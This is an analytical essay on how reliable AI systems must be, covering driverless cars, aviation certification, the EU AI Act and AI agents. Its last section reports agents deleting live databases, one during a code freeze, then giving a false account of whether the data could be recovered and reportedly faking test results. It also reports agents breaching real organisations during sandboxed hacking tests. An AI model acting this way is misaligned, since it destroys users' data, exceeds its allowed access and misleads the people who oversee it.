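Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Experiments mostly support this claim.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. One group considered human drivers and the other driverless cars. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

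Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them five to six times as safe by that measure, enough to meet the tolerable level. Showing that they meet the stricter level for deaths would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Survey respondents don't have to say what they would give up for a car that safe, or how many years they would wait for it.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan report three studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people demand such a high level of safety from driverless cars. They attribute the demand partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. People who think they are excellent drivers see no benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. The researchers found both attitudes hard to change.

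Many of these drivers may be right about themselves. If the worst tenth of drivers cause half of all deaths and everyone drives the same distance, the other nine-tenths have a death rate 56% of the average. For them, RAND's car, 10% safer than average, would be about 60% more dangerous than driving themselves. This gives ordinary people a good reason to ask for more than a slight improvement, since the car would save lives overall only if enough of the worst drivers switched to it.

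In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert for serious tasks, such as driving or reading medical scans, and trivial ones, such as picking recipes. The algorithm was always more reliable, but people rejected it more often when the consequences were serious.

Under the break-even rule, this caution is a mistake, because the advantage of a more reliable machine grows with the stakes. But it can make sense outside the laboratory, where passengers have no guaranteed success rate. Someone who doubts a company's figures has good reason to want stronger evidence when a wrong figure could kill them.

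Public anger doesn't follow the statistics either. Human drivers often run over cats without prompting calls for a vote on human driving. But after a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop in the Mission District, on 27 October 2025, neighbours built a shrine. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for local voters to have a say over whether driverless cars could operate.

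Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. The New York Times later published surveillance video of a woman crouching beside the car and trying to coax the cat out before the car moved. One cat doesn't change a crash rate, but residents could reasonably ask whether a careful driver would have noticed the woman and waited. Residents who asked this were judging the car much as the British principles do.

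People also know who the victims are, as everyone in the neighbourhood knew KitKat. Waymo (2026) claims that its cars have spared at least 841 people an injury, but it gets that number by subtracting its own crashes from the ones it would expect of human drivers, so nobody can tell voters who those people are. Kalra's concern about a backlash therefore applies even to a very safe fleet.

### Rare situations

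Most arguments over crash rates are about average-case reliability, which is how well a system performs across the normal mix of conditions. Worst-case reliability is how well it performs in the hardest conditions it will ever meet. A car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly can be excellent on average and still fail every time it meets something strange enough.

*The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (Koopman, 2018) explains why this is hard to fix. If 1,000 different strange situations each arose once in 100 billion miles and killed someone every time, together they would cause one death per 100 million miles, about the same rate as human drivers. But a fleet would meet only two or three of them in 271.3 million miles. Correcting those would remove less than 0.3% of the danger, and the next ones to appear would almost certainly be new.

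The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much of the real danger comes from situations this rare. Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, and that its crash rate would be higher if they couldn't handle the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is a good argument for situations the fleet encounters regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It provides little evidence about events that happen once in decades, or about failures that block a road without causing a crash.

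San Francisco had a failure of that kind on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in some cases a car first requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and stopped taxis blocked junctions that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service.

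Each request for help was a reasonable precaution, and the system worked well as long as the cars asked at different times. A hypothetical fleet might have 1,000 taxis and 20 remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request. If every taxi asks for help once every two hours, the workers receive 500 requests an hour and can handle 1,200, so few taxis have to wait. In a blackout, each taxi might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 20 taxis a minute, so each taxi gets an answer about every 50 minutes, driving for five of them and standing in the road for the other 45.

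The power cut caused the same uncertainty in every car, so a thousand separate precautions became correlated errors. The people assisting the cars were busiest when the city most needed clear roads. Keeping the waits short would take about 170 workers, most of whom the company would not need on an ordinary day.

A stopped taxi injures nobody directly, so a day like this can leave Waymo's safety figures almost unchanged. The figures would include a crash in which someone drove into one of its stationary cars, but not a delay to a fire engine blocked by one. Human drivers also behave badly at dark junctions, and some of them cause crashes there, but Waymo's cars all wait for the same 20 people to tell them to go.

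After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This involves the same kind of trade-off as moving the cut-off in a screening test. A car that asks for help less often will block fewer roads, but it will sometimes go when a remote worker would have told it to wait. One unnecessary stop delays a few people for a minute, but several hundred stopped cars can close part of a city, so the best setting depends on how many other cars are about to stop for the same reason.

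## Aircraft certification and the EU AI Act: writing tolerance into rules

Britain's draft principles for driverless cars describe good driving but set no maximum crash rate. Aviation regulators set maximum failure rates for an airliner's systems, with lower limits for failures that could do more harm. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories and also applies stricter rules where the possible harm is greater, but it sets no maximum failure rates.

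### The severity scale for aircraft

American regulations require airliner makers to show that any system failure that could kill several people is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines such phrases numerically. Makers may show compliance by other methods if the FAA accepts them.

| Severity | What the failure does | Highest probability per flight hour |
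|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconveniences passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or causes some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins and may kill or seriously injure a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

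From minor failures onwards, each limit is a hundredth of the one before. Under the break-even rule, that makes sense if each kind of failure is about 100 times as bad as the last. Suppose a minor failure costs $1,000, a major one $100,000, a hazardous one $10 million and a catastrophe $1 billion. Each kind of failure, occurring at its limit, would then have an expected loss of $1 per flight hour. The FAA didn't derive its scale from costs, but its limits are consistent with applying the break-even rule to costs like these.

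The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

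The figure therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would suffer one every million hours, ten times the rate the regulators wanted. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe. The FAA warns that the numbers are not targets for the accident rate.

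A limit of one in a billion per flight hour still allows some catastrophes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours, and over that time a single kind of catastrophic failure at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening. If all 100 kinds were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average, so a good safety record requires most kinds to be much rarer than the rule allows.

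### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Any calculated probability could be wrong, so the regulation also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. The FAA tells designers to assume that any one part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, which in practice means they include backups. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

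A backup doesn't help if it has already failed without anyone noticing. The FAA wants makers to eliminate hidden failures where they can and to limit how long the rest can last. One acceptable way is to keep the chance that a backup has already failed below about 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would meet this limit if the crew or the system checked it every 100 hours, but not if they checked it every 1,000. With checks every 100 hours, the main system could fail once in a million hours and the chance of losing both would still be about one in a billion per hour.

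Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from one sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not rated a malfunction of the software as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to emphasise documenting clearly what can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does this. The FAA still doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate how often pilots will make mistakes. A maker may count on the crew to deal with a failure only if they can recognise it and have time to act without an excessive workload.

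### Why testing can't prove one in a billion

A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the average driver. The equivalent test for aircraft software would take far too long. As Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to appear. Ten thousand copies would cut that to 114 years, but makers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

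The FAA's limit is ten times looser, at one failure per billion hours. It would still take three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli of NASA used data from an earlier experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers fixed the first bug and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

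Redundancy also works less well for software than for hardware, because identical copies contain the same bugs. Some designers therefore ask separate teams to write different versions of a program, then use a vote among the versions to choose each answer. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. These correlated errors may have arisen because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

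Even very long tests can miss errors like these. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. Engineers who then concluded that the versions failed independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### Careful development as a substitute

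Makers can't test complex software exhaustively, so regulators also look at the development process. The FAA wants makers to write down what a system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This process must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe, so it is far stricter for a flight control system than for a seat-back screen.

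DO-178 is the best-known software standard of this kind. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats an earlier claim that investigators have not attributed any commercial crash to a failure in software developed under it. The 737 MAX crashes don't necessarily contradict this, because the aircraft's software followed its specification, which was itself dangerous.

A careful process is indirect evidence of reliability and doesn't show how often the finished software will fail. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allowed that testing can be practical when inputs are rare. If a system receives only one input a day and a computer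 can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for one-in-a-billion reliability takes about 16 months. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so this exception doesn't help where the danger is greatest.

### Why machine learning fits badly

Conventional aircraft software starts with written requirements, and engineers can trace each piece of code back to one. A neural network that recognises runways learns from pictures instead, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a reviewer can't match to individual requirements.

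Code coverage, an important check on ordinary software, also doesn't work for neural networks. Testers measure whether their tests have run every part of the code, since an untested part may hide a bug. In a neural network, almost every part contributes to every answer, so a test with a single picture can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next picture.

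Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks. Researchers have proved safety properties of an experimental collision-avoidance network with about 300 neurons. According to Levy and Perl, such methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, which rules out their use on most modern image-recognition networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to introduce AI gradually. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels, from software that only gathers and analyses information (level 0) to automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover how developers choose their data, how they test a model, what users need to know about its limits and how operators monitor it in service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second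 proposal for 2026 that would build these general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a third version of its guidance, which is still a proposal.

EASA wants more evidence when a failure would do more harm or when people rely more heavily on the system, but it doesn't accept a lower standard of safety in return for AI's benefits. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody independently checks all its output. EASA also wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*.

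The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out a similar step-by-step approach and separates models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn. A fixed model is easier to approve because the version that flies is the same one that passed the tests. But neither agency has found a way to show that a large neural network fails less than once in a billion hours.

### The categories of the AI Act

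The EU's AI Act covers most of the economy, so its authors couldn't rely on decades of accident records from one industry. The Act divides uses of AI into four groups:

- It prohibits some practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- High-risk uses are legal, but makers must assess them before sale, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them.
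- Some uses mainly carry a duty to be open. A chatbot's users, for example, must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, including email spam filters, counts as minimal risk and has few or no duties under the Act.

A use can be classed as high-risk because it is on a list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring, marking exams, deciding who gets public benefits and several kinds of police work. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who blame lobbying for the breadth of this exemption and complain that makers mostly certify their own systems.

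The Act, as passed in 2024, also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The products the Act lists include machinery and radio equipment.

A robot vacuum's risk category depends on product law, because vacuuming isn't on the AI Act's list of sensitive purposes. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. Avoiding socks isn't a safety function, so an ordinary robot vacuum should count as minimal risk. A humanoid robot that used such software to avoid falling on people could be high-risk, even if it did the same housework. Having a camera doesn't normally change a vacuum's category, although other EU laws cover privacy and security.

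Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Makers must state in the instructions how accurate a system is and how they measured its accuracy, but the article sets no maximum failure rate. If one program for screening benefit claims wrongly refused one eligible person in 20 and another refused one in 500, both makers could argue that their accuracy was appropriate. An agency could at least compare the declared figures before choosing a program, provided the makers had measured accuracy in the same way.

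No maker has to meet this requirement yet. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to the listed purposes from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

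Aircraft mostly come under the Act indirectly, through aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15, so its engineers now have to work out what "appropriate" means for machines whose other systems have numerical limits.

### A proposal to set a number

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to set a maximum failure rate, which they call δ (delta), before a high-risk system goes on sale. The regulator would also define the conditions in which the limit applies, called ε (epsilon), such as how much glare a camera must handle. Both would be public, and developers would have to show that their systems stayed within the limit.

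The test needs no access to the inside of the system. For a network that recognises pedestrians, it would work like this:

1. The tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, for example with glare or scratches on the lens.
2. The network processes each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may help.
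4. The tester repeats this for other randomly chosen pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer when its confidence in that answer exceeds 50%, and the recorded scores average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A failure would require a score more than six standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve happens about once in a billion times. A thousand copies would be enough to draw the curve, even if the network got all of them right.

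Estimates this far from the data are unreliable. If the true standard deviation were 5.5 points, failures would be about 25 times as common. The scores also may not follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often don't when the test adds typing errors.

Their main example is a car's automatic emergency brake. They divide the permitted failure rate among different conditions, multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. They give no measured results, so the figures below are invented and use a δ of 1 in 1,000.

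| Condition | Share of driving | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary sensor noise | 100% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Total | | | 0.09% |

This brake passes because 0.09% is below the 0.1% limit. In a sunnier city where cars faced glare 20% of the time, the same brake would reach 0.11% and fail.

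Levy and Perl set δ for their brake at one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation, but their method can't realistically confirm a rate that low. The formula they use for the sampling margin, Hoeffding's inequality, requires at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

pictures, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that should fail. With α at 1%, a δ of 1 in 100 takes about 23,000 pictures and a δ of 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million. A δ of one in a billion takes 2.3 billion billion, and a computer that processed a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the formula is very cautious, but even simple counting would take 4.6 billion pictures without an error.

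That calculation also treats δ as a rate per picture, but the aviation limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each were a separate chance to fail, the limit per picture would have to be 36,000 times lower than the hourly limit.

In one comparison with an exact calculation on text, the method estimated a model's reliability to within 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy is excellent when the permitted failure rate is 5%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a permitted rate of one in a billion.

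The test also starts only with pictures that the network classifies correctly. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair in perfect light, the test excludes that picture. A regulator would need to measure such errors separately. The certificate also wouldn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε.

These problems are much smaller when δ is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The proposal is therefore more convincing for systems that sort documents or inspect products than for Levy and Perl's own example, an emergency brake.

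### The case for categories

The FDA's minimum accuracy for IDx-DR shows that a regulator can set a numerical standard for medical AI. But IDx-DR does only one task, and eye specialists can usually agree on the right answer. A hiring program's decisions can't be checked the same way, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. The program might also make few mistakes overall while rejecting older applicants unfairly. Levy and Perl leave fairness out of their certificate, so a system could pass their test and still do the kind of harm that put hiring on the EU's list.

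Categories also work better when people put the same software to a new use. The American rule on medical translation, for example, applies whenever the text is critical, even if nobody has measured the program again. A general-purpose language model has far too many uses for a regulator to set a separate δ for each. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a certificate also becomes invalid if conditions change substantially, and somebody has to notice the change.

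For rare disasters, there may be no reliable number to compare with δ. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) discuss dangers from the most advanced AI models, such as help with making biological weapons, and warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions. These estimates may produce a very wide range of plausible values instead of a clear threshold. They still recommend setting thresholds, with generous safety margins, because waiting for perfect ones would leave people unprotected.

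Regulating by category treats a high-risk system that fails once in 20 cases the same as one that fails once in 2,000, and a maker who has completed the paperwork has little reason to lower the failure rate. A sensible regulator could use categories to decide which systems need scrutiny, then set maximum failure rates for those whose tasks have a clear right answer.

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in return for faster travel without stating how many. They think it is more honest to state the number, and argue that the public should help choose it. The British regulators who worked on Concorde could start from a known accident rate, but many new uses of AI have no such record. One in a billion is also easy to defend because it sounds like never. A minister would find it much harder to announce that one eligible claimant in 300 may wrongly lose their benefits,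 even if human officials currently make more mistakes than that.

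## AI assistants and agents: from drafts to irreversible actions

How much harm a general-purpose language model's mistakes can do depends largely on what people let it do. If it drafts a bad email, the user can read the draft and discard it. An agent is a program that lets the model choose and carry out a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent with access to someone's mailbox could send the bad email, or delete the mailbox, before anyone had reviewed what it was doing.

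### Drafts and code that someone can check

A draft does no harm until somebody uses it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. Programmers can also check much of it automatically. For example, someone who wants a function that sorts dates can write ten lists with known answers and run the function on them in under a second. If it fails, the programmer has lost very little and can ask again.

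Code can pass its tests and still be useless, as Bowman found with his program. METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar problem with agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### When a 50% success rate is useful

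When a failure does no harm, L in the break-even rule is zero. An attempt is then worth making if the average value it produces, (1 − p)v, exceeds c, the cost of asking for the work and checking it. A model that fails half the time is therefore useful if c is less than v/2, half the value of a success.

Suppose a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour has a one-hour job to do. A success saves the hour, so v is $100. If writing the request and checking the answer takes 15 minutes and the model costs $3 to run, c is $28 and each attempt gains $22 on average. If checking takes so long that c rises to $78, each attempt loses $28 on average, and the programmer would do better to write the code by hand.

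The condition holds only if the user recognises failures and the failures do no other harm. Suppose this programmer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $500 to repair later. Half of all attempts fail, so this happens in 5% of attempts and adds $25 to the average cost. The $22 gain becomes a $3 loss, even though the model is as accurate as before.

### How long a task an agent can finish

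METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by the time people need for it. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

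Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. An owner who wants it to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% therefore has to assign tasks about a tenth as long.

METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, so those two points are enough to extend it:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
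| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the 99% figure could be far off. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Still, the table shows why an agent that completes half-day projects may not be safe to leave alone with a five-minute job that has to go right.

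Horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes on a newer set of tasks, though a correction that March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks weren't long enough. It says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the gap between them probably hasn't closed.

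The figures also come from tidy tasks with clear goals, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. METR describes a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew at similar rates in these areas but differed greatly in length, so a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how long an agent can safely run a shop.

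Trying again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it completes 50% of all tasks on the first attempt but only 62.5% within three attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would complete 87.5% within three. After one failure, a second attempt has a one in six chance of working, so it is worth making only if c is less than a sixth of v.

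### Small errors over many steps

Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do for a robot making a bed, but an agent may take a hundred steps instead of ten. If each step works 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 work is 37%.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

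If an agent catches and repairs 80% of its own errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes an uncorrected error rate of 0.2%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

Real agents don't fit the simple multiplication well. If Claude Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have come with an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. Some short tasks must have been unusually hard for it, while others several hours long were well within its ability, so an owner can't predict from length alone which jobs will fail.

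### A shop run by Claude

In early 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which later tested language models on a small wheeled robot. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler, because the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

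Claudius ran the shop badly. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them questioned the discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For about a day, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

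Claudius's mistakes lost some money and puzzled some employees. Anthropic wrote that AI "won't have to be perfect to be adopted", as long as it can compete with people at a lower cost in some cases. Claudius didn't meet this break-even rule, since Anthropic said it wouldn't hire the agent.

Newer models and better tools made the shop more profitable, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, could now see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent to manage Claudius worked less well. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses and their errors were correlated.

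Both agents also agreed to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, but backed out when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. The contract was worth $260, and Claudius couldn't have paid without asking a person, because Anthropic had given it no payment tool. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

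In April 2026 Andon Labs put more money at risk when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. People signed the three-year lease, which commits the company to $270,000 at $7,500 a month.

Luna scheduled no one for the opening day but persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting put the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that another agent, at the company's Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The baristas displayed the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers.

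A wrong decision about a person's job is more serious than a surplus of eggs. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, but Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. An ordinary business using the same software might not make that promise.

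### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning nothing was to change. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. He later recovered the data. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own instructions, a rollback would reverse database changes. The agent had also reportedly produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, named after Lemkin's company. A user who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes may therefore be misinformed.

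Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers use, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes a Fast Company article that said the incident was not a catastrophic software failure, since Replit could recover the data. That fairly describes the outcome, but Lemkin had believed for a time that the data was gone.

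A similar deletion in April 2026 was harder to undo. PocketOS, a car rental software start-up, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. The hosting company stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single command erase both without asking for confirmation.

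These details come mostly from Crane and partly from the agent's account, which is weak evidence of why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution for this reason and adds that the company eventually got its data back.

### Permissions, reversibility and detection

The shops and the databases differ less in how often the agents made mistakes than in what happened afterwards:

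| Case | What the agent could do alone | Could people undo it? | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Set prices and give discounts | Rarely, but each sale lost little | Customers pointed it out |
| Andon Market | Spend money and manage staff | Some purchases, but a dismissal less easily | A missing shop assistant was obvious |
| Replit | Delete live data | Yes, by a rollback | The agent reported the deletion but wrongly ruled out recovery |
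| PocketOS | Delete live data and backups | Eventually | The service went down |

Anthropic limited what Claudius could buy by withholding a payment tool. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore because it could still delete data. Replit's later separation of databases, like the withheld payment tool, limits what the agent is able to do, so it protects users even if the agent follows instructions no more reliably than before.

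Removing every permission would remove most of an agent's usefulness, and few of its actions are dangerous. An agent might take 1,000 actions a week, ten of which could destroy data. If each of those ten has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and an error costs $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a week. Approving all 1,000 actions at a minute each would take a person nearly 17 hours. Approving only the ten would take ten minutes and could prevent the same loss, if the person read each request.

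A working backup lowers the cost of mistakes but doesn't make them less frequent. If restoring the data costs $2,000 instead of $100,000, the expected loss in this example falls to $20 a week. PocketOS had backups, but the command that erased its data also erased the backups, so they gave much less protection than two independent copies would have.

### Tests that reached real organisations

An agent's owner can also be wrong about what the agent can access. Laboratories test agents' hacking skills in environments that are meant to be isolated, so that a successful break-in harms nobody. In 2026 several laboratories found that agents had reached real organisations during such tests. OpenAI described one case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude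 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The laboratories had wrongly treated the tests as low-stakes. A laboratory might estimate that a failed run wastes $50 of computing time. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the test isn't isolated and the agent then does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is another $1,000 a run, 20 times the cost the laboratory had counted. Repeating the test doesn't average out the risk, because a gap in the isolation can affect every run in the same environment.

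### Are agents becoming more reliable?

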